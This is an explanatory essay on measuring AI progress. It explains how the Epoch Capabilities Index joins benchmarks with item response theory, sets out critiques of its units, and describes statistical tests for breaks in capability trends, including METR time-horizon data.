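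The usual significance tests would also need care because they treat the models as a random sample from a larger population, and Kearns doubts that language models form such a population. Repeating the analysis with each developer's models left out in turn would again be a useful check.

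## Placing all models on one capability scale

As harder benchmarks replace saturated ones, old and new models share few informative scores. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, can compare students who sat different exams by estimating each student's ability and each test's difficulty together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea to AI models. When a benchmark score jumps, researchers can then check whether general ability jumped too.

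### How the scale joins benchmarks

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). It predicts the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

$$\text{score}=\sigma\big(a_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the benchmark's slope. The logistic link function σ turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a score between 0 and 100%. A model should score 50% when its ability equals the difficulty, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. The log-odds of a score equal *a*(*C* − *D*).

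A model that has taken two benchmarks can link other models that have taken only one of them. In this made-up example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1:

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | Not tested |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| Late | Not tested | 73% |

If the old benchmark's difficulty is set at 0, the early model's ability is also 0, because it scored 50%. The middle model's 88% on the old benchmark has log-odds of about 2, so its ability is 2. Its 27% on the new benchmark has log-odds of about −1, so that benchmark has a difficulty of 3. The late model's 73% on the new benchmark puts it one unit above that difficulty, at 4. The late model is therefore four units above the early one, although they have no test in common.

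The result depends heavily on the middle model. If luck had raised its score on the old benchmark from 88% to 92%, the late model's estimated ability would be about 0.45 higher. A rise from 50% to 54% would have added only 0.16. Scores near the floor or ceiling are therefore unreliable for linking benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10% and 90%.

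Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. They used no release dates or training compute, so the method did not force estimated ability to rise over time, though it did rise.

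The scores alone can't fix the zero point or the size of the unit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI now fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ratios between these numbers are meaningless, as they are for degrees Celsius, so GPT-5 is not "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

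The current index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, has an ECI of 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. Epoch AI reports that the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so this 5-point interval spans more than four months of progress. A gap of two or three points between successive releases is therefore weak evidence of a jump.

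The method is least reliable for new benchmarks that every model still fails. A score of 2% has log-odds of −3.9, so the benchmark could have a slope of 1 and lie 3.9 units above the model, or have a slope of 4 and lie only about one unit above it. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The slope also determines how abruptly scores will rise, and it is hard to estimate from the data until the rise has begun.

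### Steady ability and sudden scores

Suppose that ability rises by exactly one unit a year. The table shows the expected scores on two benchmarks in the years around the date when ability equals their difficulty:

| Years before or after that date | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with slope 4 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% | 99.8% |
| Benchmark with slope 1 | 18% | 38% | 62% | 82% |

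In the middle year, the score on the steep benchmark rises from 12% to 88%, while the score on the shallow one rises from 38% to 62%. On the steep benchmark, a straight line through the first two scores predicts about 24% for the third, which is 64 points too low. On the shallow benchmark, the same method predicts 57%, which is five points too low. Under the extrapolation definition, steady growth in ability therefore counts as sudden on the steep benchmark and gradual on the shallow one.

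Real benchmarks have slopes like these. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4: WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The slope is 0.08 per ECI point for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. If ability rises by 14 points a year, those slopes become about 1.1 and 2.9 per year. Over the year centred on the point when ability equals the benchmarks' difficulty, the expected score would rise from 36% to 64% on WeirdML and from 19% to 81% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% would take about 35 ECI points, or two and a half years, on WeirdML and about 13 points, or 11 months, on ARC-AGI.

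Slopes differ partly because benchmarks have different mixes of questions. A score jumps when many questions switch from wrong to right at about the same level of ability. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of equal difficulty separate models very well, but only within a narrow range. Designers can widen the range by mixing difficulties, but this leaves few questions at each level and makes the results noisier.

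Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that humans can solve, rose quickly after the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. The best AI score at release was 0.5%, according to the April revision of the Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The Foundation reported a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July (*Claude Opus 5*) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Astra's score was on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Over the same period, the ECI continued to rise at its earlier pace. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists the model at 167, 17 points above GPT-5, which was released 13 months earlier.

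The three ARC-AGI-3 scores are consistent with ability rising steadily and scores climbing steeply with ability. In log-odds they are −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5, a rise of roughly one unit a month both before and after July. But three scores from different models can't establish a curve. For steady growth in ECI to produce the whole rise, the benchmark would need a slope of 0.8 to 0.9 per ECI point, about four times that of ARC-AGI. That is possible, but choosing a slope to match the rise only redescribes it. A better test would be whether other models with similar ECI values get similar scores on ARC-AGI-3.

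Other causes could have contributed. Developers may have worked on this kind of task once the benchmark was public. The harness also matters a great deal. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. Ho and colleagues found that general ability predicts scores well on most benchmarks, with some exceptions. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. A sudden gain on ARC-AGI-3 could likewise be specific to the skills it tests, with no change in the trend on the other benchmarks in the index.

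### Are the units equal?

The argument that ability rose steadily while a score jumped assumes that a unit of ability means the same everywhere on the scale. Statisticians call this an interval scale. Celsius is one, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is as much warming as going from 20 to 30. An ordinal scale gives only the order, like finishing positions in a race. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

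Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmark scores can't support this claim. He accepts that the index ranks models reasonably well, but he objects to drawing conclusions from the distances between them, which rules out most statements about the speed of progress.

His first point is that the link function determines the distances. Suppose four models, released a year apart, take one benchmark with a slope of 1. The table shows their ability relative to the benchmark's difficulty under the logistic curve, and under a straight line that is equally steep in the middle and stops at 0 and 100%:

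| Score | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability under the logistic curve | −2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Ability under the straight line | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Under the logistic curve, the models improve by about two units every year. Under the straight line, the last year's gain is about a quarter of the previous year's. Lewis compares this with IQ tests, which traditionally convert people's ranks into a bell curve. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the test's designers chose that curve.

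Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the overall picture. ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks on the index, so using only the ranks would hardly change the graph.

His more serious point is that benchmarks change along with the models, because designers want tests that separate today's best models and the ones they expect soon. Suppose ability rises steadily by one unit a year and a new benchmark has a slope of 2. The scores would be identical if the slope were 1 and progress sped up to two units a year at the level where the benchmark becomes informative, because only the product of slope and pace affects them.

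Benchmarks that cover ability levels below and above the change can distinguish the two cases only if researchers know what shape those benchmarks' curves should have. The ECI assumes that all benchmarks follow the same logistic curve, differing only in position and slope. A rise from 27% to 50% must then represent as much progress as a rise from 73% to 88%, whether the test covers coding, science or vision. Lewis sees no good reason to expect this, and he notes that the real curves vary in how S-shaped they are.

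If each benchmark can have its own curve, the scores reveal only the order of the models. Take every ability *C* and replace it with *C′* = *e*ᶜ, and let *K* = *e*ᴰ. The predicted scores stay exactly the same if the curves change to match:

$$\sigma\big(a(C-D)\big)=\frac{(C')^{a}}{(C')^{a}+K^{a}}$$

Ability that rises by one unit a year on the old scale multiplies by about 2.7 every year on the new one. Linear and exponential growth can't be distinguished from the scores, because both versions predict the same score for every model on every benchmark. The same is true of any transformation that keeps the models in order, so Mokken scaling, a method that assumes only that more able test-takers do better, ranks them without measuring the distances between them.

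The Rasch model, at the other extreme, gives every benchmark the same slope, so one unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark. When slopes differ, that factor varies between benchmarks. With slopes of 4 and 1, one unit multiplies the odds by 55 on one benchmark and by 2.7 on the other.

| Method | What it assumes | What the scale supports |
|---|---|---|
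| Rasch model | The same curve and the same slope for every benchmark | Distances in the log-odds of success |
| IRT with slopes, as in the ECI | The same curve, with a different slope for each benchmark | Distances, if the assumed curve is right |
| Mokken scaling | Better models have higher expected scores | Order only |

Lewis thinks someone might, with great effort, assemble a set of AI benchmarks with equal slopes. Even then, the scale would measure success at answering the questions, not the ability people want to know about. If one person gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better.

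He also borrows a puzzle from Joel Michell, a critic of measurement in psychology. If every question were perfect, so that all models above a certain level passed it and all models below that level failed, the test would rank the models without error but give no information about the distances between them. A test can measure distances only when models near a question's threshold sometimes pass and sometimes fail. Lewis suggests that it is odd for a scale to lose its units as the measurement gets better, though he allows that the smooth variation may itself be informative.

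Psychologists have had the same difficulty with human tests. They track children through school by linking easier tests for younger pupils to harder tests for older ones, a procedure called vertical scaling. Depending on the method, the children's progress can appear to speed up or slow down as they get older. A human test can have hundreds of questions and thousands of test-takers, whereas the ECI covers around 200 models and treats each of a few dozen benchmarks as one question.

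Lewis found some signs that the benchmarks themselves have changed. Those released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Many of them test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit the reasoning models that arrived at about the same time. He suspects this contributed to an apparent acceleration in the index, but he calls the evidence far from conclusive. The older benchmarks' slopes might look shallow only because recent models all score near the maximum on them.

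An odd result from Ho and colleagues also fits the objection. As Lewis recounts, their scale made the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later step seem less impressive, or that the early models had too few scores. Lewis replies that nothing guaranteed that distances on the scale would match how impressive each step seemed.

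### Other curves and outside measures

One good reply to Lewis is that the broad results hold with a different curve. Ho and colleagues compared the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, and the two fitted almost equally well, with R² values of 0.8641 and 0.8683. Lewis is therefore right that we can't tell from the data which curve is correct. But the two curves differ much less in the middle of the range than near the ends. A score of 73% puts a model 0.99 units above the benchmark's difficulty on the logistic curve and 0.92 on the straight line, whereas a score of 98% puts it 3.9 units above on the logistic curve and 1.9 on the straight line. If most models have several scores in the middle range, errors at the ends will have a limited effect on their estimated ability.

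This reply answers the objection about which curve to use, but not the one about whether all benchmarks share a curve, because both versions assume they do. A more relevant test would let the curve's shape change gradually with difficulty and measure how much change it takes to make steady progress look fast or slow. The ECI's distances would be more credible if this took distortions far larger than any visible in the scores. If slight distortions were enough, claims about pace would need other evidence.

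Another reply is that the scale predicts something outside the benchmarks used to build it. Ho and colleagues compared their ability estimates with METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. They fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models and validated it on the rest, with an R² of 0.85. GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath gave 0.97, but on only about ten models.

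The combined scale is evidently more useful than most single benchmarks, but the result is weaker evidence that its units are equal. Newer models tend to do better on both measures, which would produce a high correlation even if the scale's distances between models were wrong. The straight-line relation is with the logarithm of the horizon, rather than the horizon itself. When the ECI launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so steady progress in ECI points means exponential progress in hours. A reader commenting on Lewis's post argues that the two measures express the same thing in different units. If so, we can't tell from their agreement which one is linear in ability.

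Training compute can be used for a similar check. Within three families of Llama models, ability on Ho and colleagues' scale rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 0.41 units in the first family, 0.46 in Llama 2 and 0.28 in Llama 3.1. If the units were equal and the families differed only in efficiency, the three gains should be about the same. Llama 3.1's smaller gain could mean that the scale is compressed at higher levels, but each family has only four models, and their training differed in other ways.

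Another reader of Lewis's post points out that temperature scales also began as conventions. Thermometers that use different physical effects can agree at two fixed points and disagree in between. Lewis also describes how scientists settled on a scale by connecting it to a theory and to other measurements. We could justify the units of a capability scale in the same way if simple laws relating capability to compute, training time or economic value all held on that scale. At present, each of those relations requires its own choice of logarithm.

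For now, claims about the order of models depend little on how the scale is built, but claims that progress has changed pace depend on it much more and should at least hold under different link functions and selections of benchmarks. Lewis suggests replacing broad questions about capability with specific ones. To judge whether AI is a serious cybersecurity risk, for example, one could look at incidents, insurance premiums and tests of hacking ability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly recommends tracking concrete milestones and comparing sample outputs from different models.

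### Several abilities instead of one

A single scale gives each test-taker one score and implies that those with higher scores should do better on every benchmark. This doesn't hold when people are compared with AI models. Most people find ARC-AGI puzzles easy but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

Multidimensional IRT gives each test-taker several abilities and gives each benchmark a separate slope for each of them:

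$$\text{score}=\sigma\big(a_1C_1+a_2C_2+\dots-d\big)$$

Suppose an agent benchmark has a slope of 3 for planning and 1 for knowledge, while a science benchmark has a slope of 1 for planning and 3 for knowledge. A model scores 27% on both. If its planning improves by one unit and its knowledge stays the same, its expected score rises to 88% on the agent benchmark but only to 50% on the science benchmark. A single index would show a moderate gain and leave the rest of the jump on the agent benchmark unexplained.

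A 2026 version of the ECI has four such abilities, which correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicts scores left out of the fit better than a single index does. However, repeated fits at first produced different sets of axes. This is the rotation problem from factor analysis, made worse because only about 6% of the table of scores is filled in.

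The fits agreed on one set of axes only after the researchers added assumptions about how groups of people rank and how models improve. One assumption pushes the estimated ability of each new release in a model family above that of the previous one, by an amount that grows with the time between them. This is reasonable for filling gaps, but it makes the index less suitable for testing whether progress is sudden, because the estimate for a model with few scores can partly reflect the assumption of steady improvement. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently. Each axis still uses a logistic curve, so Lewis's objection applies to all four axes.

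### Scales built from task demands

In IRT, a benchmark counts as difficult if the models in the sample do badly on it. The ADeLe Team criticise this circularity because adding new models or benchmarks can shift the whole scale. They also point out that factor analysis will miss any ability that all the models in a generation have or lack.

Their alternative, ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels), defines the scales before testing any models. It covers 18 capabilities, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. For each one, a rubric based on expert input describes what makes a question more or less demanding. Every question is rated on all 18 scales. A question about a rare disease, for example, might demand a lot of specialist knowledge but almost no quantitative reasoning. A model's ability profile then comes from its success rate at each level of each scale.

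The team tested whether these profiles could predict which individual questions a model would get right. They measured how often the predictions ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.50. For 15 models, the scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks, and from 0.73 to 0.85 on tasks left out of the fitting. The modest drop suggests the ratings capture something that carries over between tasks.

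Demand ratings could also help explain a sudden jump in a benchmark's scores, because they would show, before any model passes, whether nearly all of its questions have the same demand level. The scales stay fixed when new models appear, so refitting can't create an apparent change in the pace of progress.

The step from level 2 to level 3 may still not be as large as the step from level 3 to level 4, because the size of each step depends on how the rubric defines the levels. The choice of 18 capabilities is also partly a convention, although the team say it matters less than whether the resulting profiles predict performance. The first version dates from March 2025, and the most advanced of its 15 models was OpenAI's o1. The team have called for newer versions to cover the models and agents released since then.

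## Dating a change of pace and testing it

Once every model is scored on one scale, researchers can test for a sudden change in the strictest sense, a break in the trend too large for noise to explain. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a natural candidate for this test because Epoch AI fits it without release dates, and including them could smooth away a break. Any result still depends on the assumption that equal distances on the index are equal gains, which Lewis disputes.

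### A jump in level or a change in slope

A trend can break in two ways, and one equation covers both. If *y* is the score, *t* is time and *T* is the date of the break, then

$$y=a+bt+D\,\big[c+d\,(t-T)\big]+e$$

where *D* is 0 before the break and 1 after it, and *e* is noise. The jump in level is *c*, and the change in slope is *d*.

Suppose the best models gain 6 points a year. After a single jump of 6 points, they stay 6 points, or one year, ahead of the old trend. If the pace doubles instead, they are 6 points ahead after one year, 12 after two and 18 after three. The two cases look alike for the first year or so but lead to very different forecasts.

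In its latest ECI trend, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and to non-reasoning models. Each line uses only models that set a record for their type. The reasoning line covers 13 models from September 2024 to June 2026 and rises by 14 points a year. The non-reasoning line covers ten models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and rises by 6 points a year.

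On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the lines were at 137.3 and 132.6. The jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the slower pace. The difference in slope adds almost 8 points a year, so after about seven months it has added more than the jump.

### Testing a date chosen in advance

The Chow test asks whether two lines, one on each side of a given date, fit much better than one line. If RSS is the sum of squared errors around the fitted lines, *n* is the number of points and each line has two coefficients, the test statistic is

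$$F=\frac{(\text{RSS}_{\text{one}}-\text{RSS}_{\text{two}})/2}{\text{RSS}_{\text{two}}/(n-4)}$$

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test compares the improvement with the noise that remains.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. Fitting a single line to those records leaves a residual sum of squares (RSS) of 237. Splitting the records at 12 September 2024 and fitting a line to each part lowers the RSS to 133. This gives an *F* of (104/2)/(133/13), or about 5.1. If there were no break, *F* would exceed 3.8 only 5% of the time, so this date passes the test at the 5% level. In the split fit, the score jumps 4.7 points at the break, and the slope rises from 8.3 to 13.5 points a year.

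The test assumes equal noise on both sides of the break, but the variance around the earlier line is about ten times the variance around the later one, mostly because of a few models from 2021 and 2022. The test also assumes that whoever picked the date had not looked at the scores first.

### Searching for an unknown date

When researchers don't know the date, they can calculate *F* for every possible split and take the largest value. Trying many dates gives more chances of a large *F* by luck, so the cut-off has to be higher. For a long series, the usual 5% cut-off for two coefficients is 3.0, but it rises to 5.86 if the search covers every date except those in the first and last 15% of the data. The September 2024 split would fail that stricter test.

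*F* reaches its maximum of 11.2 when the break falls between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, rather than in September 2024. The lines before and after this break rise by 14.6 and 16.0 points a year, almost the same pace. On this reading, progress was fast in 2022, stalled for most of a year after GPT-4, and then resumed at about its old speed.

That reading depends on very little early data. The first line has only five records, four of them from a 14-week period, and Epoch's 90% interval for the earliest model, DeepMind's Gopher, runs from 82 to 110. The standard cut-offs for *F* don't quite suit a short series with a trend. It would be safer to simulate many series with one steady trend and realistic noise, run the same search on each, and see how often it produces an *F* of at least 11.

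Segmented regression is another way to search. It fits connected or separate lines with a break at each candidate date and keeps the date with the smallest error. To decide whether the break is worth having at all, researchers often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\text{BIC}=n\ln(\text{RSS}/n)+k\ln n$$

Here *k* is the number of quantities estimated, including the date. A lower BIC is better, and each extra quantity raises the BIC unless it reduces the error enough to compensate.

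Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for the break and required the two lines to meet there, which allows a change in slope but no jump. The best date was 8 April 2024. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, 1.85 times as fast, and using two lines instead of one lowered the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0 (lower is better). The two-line version also had the lower BIC in about 80% of 2,000 resampled sets of records. The same formula gives 41.9 for the fast-stall-fast version, which allows a jump. Requiring the lines to meet therefore helped make a stall look like an acceleration.

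People also disagree about how much weight to give a BIC. In *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter calls the BIC unprincipled for this purpose. The commenter would start from subjective odds, such as 4 to 1 in favour of a single line, and update them on the data. Epoch's figures imply a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of the break, which is the number by which to multiply the starting odds of a break. Odds of 4 to 1 against the break would then become about 1.4 to 1 in favour, or a probability of 59%.

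### Putting an interval on the date

A break date is an estimate, so it needs an interval. The usual method is bootstrapping, which resamples the models many times. For each sample, the analyst finds the records, refits the lines and notes the best break date. The middle 90% of those dates form the interval.

For the ECI, Epoch AI obtained these intervals:

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
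|---|---|---|
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |
| Slope before, points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after, points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |

The date could fall anywhere in a 17-month period that ends before the first reasoning models were released, yet Epoch AI says the acceleration roughly coincides with their rise. One explanation for the mismatch is that connected lines can't represent a jump in September 2024, so the steeper line has to start earlier to reach the higher scores in time.

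But progress among non-reasoning models had sped up too. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, their best score rose by only 0.3 points in almost a year, from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, then by 11.1 points in the next year, up to GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year hides this acceleration, which reasoning at the time of use cannot explain.

### Watching for a change as it happens

A cumulative-sum test doesn't require the researcher to choose a date for the change in advance. The researcher fits a trend to the scores of the first few models, predicts the next score, records the error, then refits and repeats, adding up the errors in order. Under a stable trend, positive and negative errors tend to cancel, but after an acceleration the models keep scoring above the forecast and the sum drifts upwards.

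Suppose the typical error is 1 point and six models in a row each beat the forecast by 1 point. No single result is unusual, but the sum of six independent errors would typically be about √6, or 2.4, so a total of 6 is about 2.4 times the typical size. The test requires errors from predictions of new models. Krakauer's test on the strength of the general factor instead used overlapping windows, which drift even without a break.

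Early detection would be valuable if AI systems began to speed up AI research. In simulations that assumed one clear breakpoint, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of pace within two to three months. Detection may be harder in real records. Epoch AI's reasoning line, fitted to models up to 9 June 2026, predicts a score of 165.3 for a record set on 3 September, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra, released that day, scored 167, which is within the interval. But if the pace had doubled on 9 June, the expected score would have been 168.6, which is also within the interval.

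### A calculation from four models

It is easy to get a more dramatic result by picking a few models. These scores come from the edition of the index that Epoch AI used to measure how long each leading model stayed on top:

| Model | Release | ECI | Change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 4.2 points in 15 months, or 3.3 a year |
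| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.9 | 5.9 points in 12 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | 25.4 points in 19 months, or 15.8 a year |

The rate of progress appears to have risen almost fivefold, from 3.3 to 15.8, with a large jump between the two periods. In Epoch's regression, the rate less than doubles, from 8.3 to 15.5. The rates after the break are almost equal in the two estimates, so most of the difference comes from the rates before it.

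The regression starts with Gopher, 15 months before GPT-4. The record rose by about 22 points between the two models, or 17 a year, which raises the average for the whole early period. The hand calculation starts from GPT-4, which scored about 3 points above the non-reasoning trend line at its release, so any slope measured from it will be too low.

The hand calculation also treats the 5.9-point jump as a separate event, whereas connected lines can only fit it by changing the slopes or the date of the change in pace. When Epoch AI used separate lines and data from 2023 onwards, the contrast was 14 to 6, or a little over twofold.

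The jump itself is uncertain. The September 2026 table gives o1-preview a 90% interval from 132.2 to 139.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130, so the gain could be anything from about 2 to 9 points. (OpenAI released o1-mini on the same day, and its slightly higher score makes it the actual record-holder.)

### Eight curves and four measures

A trend can also speed up gradually, without any break. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, researchers compared eight curves by how well each predicted later models:

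| Curve | What it implies |
|---|---|
| One straight line | A constant pace |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump and a change of slope between the two types |
| Line with at most one break, chosen by BIC | A change at a date found from the data |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
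| Power law | Acceleration at a rate set by the exponent |
| Exponential | A pace that grows by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | A pace that becomes infinite at a finite date |

They applied these curves to four measures: the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022; the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon; a maths index built with item response theory from several sets of competition and research problems; and a similar index for WeirdML V2.

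The comparison used an expanding window, in which researchers fit each curve to the early models' scores, predict the later ones, then add one more model to the fit and repeat. Suppose half-yearly scores are 10, 12, 14, 16, 20 and 24. A straight line through the first four predicts 18 and 20 for the last two, 2 and 4 points too low. Refitted with the fifth score, it predicts 21.6 for the sixth, still 2.4 too low. A curve that accelerates would do better here but would tend to overshoot on a steady series. The test therefore penalises curves that fit past scores closely but predict later ones badly.

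The first windows ended in January 2024 for METR's horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for maths and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each window. It prepared each data set in four ways, using records, the main numbered releases of three developers, and two kinds of daily series. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

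The study found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its measures: the ECI, METR's horizon and the maths index. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across these three. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so the study couldn't determine a single growth rate or show that the change was abrupt.

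Epoch tested how stable the rankings were by leaving out one model at a time, or a tenth of a daily series, and checking whether a different curve ranked first. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch describes this as an approximate check, not a formal test.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Models there get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and developers may not have trained them for these conditions. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

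The winning curve had an advantage over the others because the researchers already knew that reasoning models would matter. A forecaster in June 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a second line to. The distinction between reasoning models and other models is also blurry. Epoch notes that developers began using more computing power to run models, more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning within the same few months. The fit can't separate these causes.

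All three measures that show acceleration lean towards maths and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. They also overlap, because the ECI includes maths benchmarks, so together they are weaker evidence than three independent results would be. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

### METR's time horizon

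METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the horizon by timing skilled people on tasks of many lengths and having models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a logistic curve to the chance of success:

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is one hour and *β* is 0.6, the model completes 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about 12 minutes.

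A steady pace on this measure means a constant doubling time. Epoch AI's table has METR's older horizon values, from which one can calculate:

| Period | Horizon at start and end | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.15 to 5.4 minutes | 198 |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 5.4 to 18.7 minutes | 258 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18.7 to 289 minutes | 132 |

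On this measure, progress also slowed after GPT-4, but it was faster in the last period than in the first, so the recent pace is more than a recovery from a stall. Epoch's own search found a 40% acceleration beginning in October 2024.

The figures for single periods are rough. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out five days before Claude Opus 4.5 and had a horizon of 162 minutes. Ending the last period with that model instead gives a doubling time of 166 days. The interval for Opus 4.5's horizon runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes, which alone would allow a doubling time anywhere from 86 to 205 days.

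*Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised METR's tasks and estimates, and put the horizon's doubling time at about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These periods overlap, so the estimates are not independent, and the one for the shortest period is the most sensitive to individual models. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. If the correction grew evenly from zero to 20% between January 2024 and November 2025, the 89-day doubling time would rise only to about 93 days. In May, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon.

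The newest models can do nearly every task in METR's set, so their horizons depend on a few very long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. The website Globaia puts the latest horizon at roughly 17 hours in April 2026 and notes that METR considers values above 16 hours less reliable. METR's chart therefore can't show whether the pace changed again later in 2026.

METR has also looked for acceleration at Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary of an assessment dated 5 November 2026, METR estimated that progress there had about doubled, but said the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. The benchmark part of the assessment used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. Adding unreleased models to the end of a series gives those results earlier dates than their release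 dates would, so a fair comparison also needs internal dates for the older models.

### Errors that look like a break

Several ordinary features of the data can create a false break or make a real one look more certain than it is:

| Problem | How it shows | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A record is the maximum so far and can never fall | Flat stretches and very small new records | Use all main releases, including the disappointing ones |
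| Neighbouring releases share a base model or method | Long runs of points above or below the line | Resample whole developers, or blocks of time |
| Someone chose the date after seeing the scores | The break sits at the most striking step | Use the stricter cut-off, or test the date on other data |
| Developers release models more often than before | Points crowd together after the break | Weight equal periods equally |
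| There are few early points | The first slope changes when one model is left out | Try several starting dates and report the intervals |

Running maxima are biased towards lucky scores. If models have equal ability and measurement errors of about 2 points, the best of five will score about 2.3 points too high on average, and the best of 20 about 3.7. Releasing 20 models instead of five can therefore raise the record by about 1.4 points without any progress. Epoch AI counts any model that beats the record as a new leader, even when the gap is within the margin of error. GPT-5 Pro, for example, beat GPT-5 by only 0.3 points in the September table.

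Record-setting models now come out much more often. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, while the median lead among the 17 later leaders was about seven weeks. A regression on records therefore gives most of its weight to the recent period, which has more of them. Using a daily series corrects for this but adds no information, because the hundreds of interpolated values still come from a handful of models.

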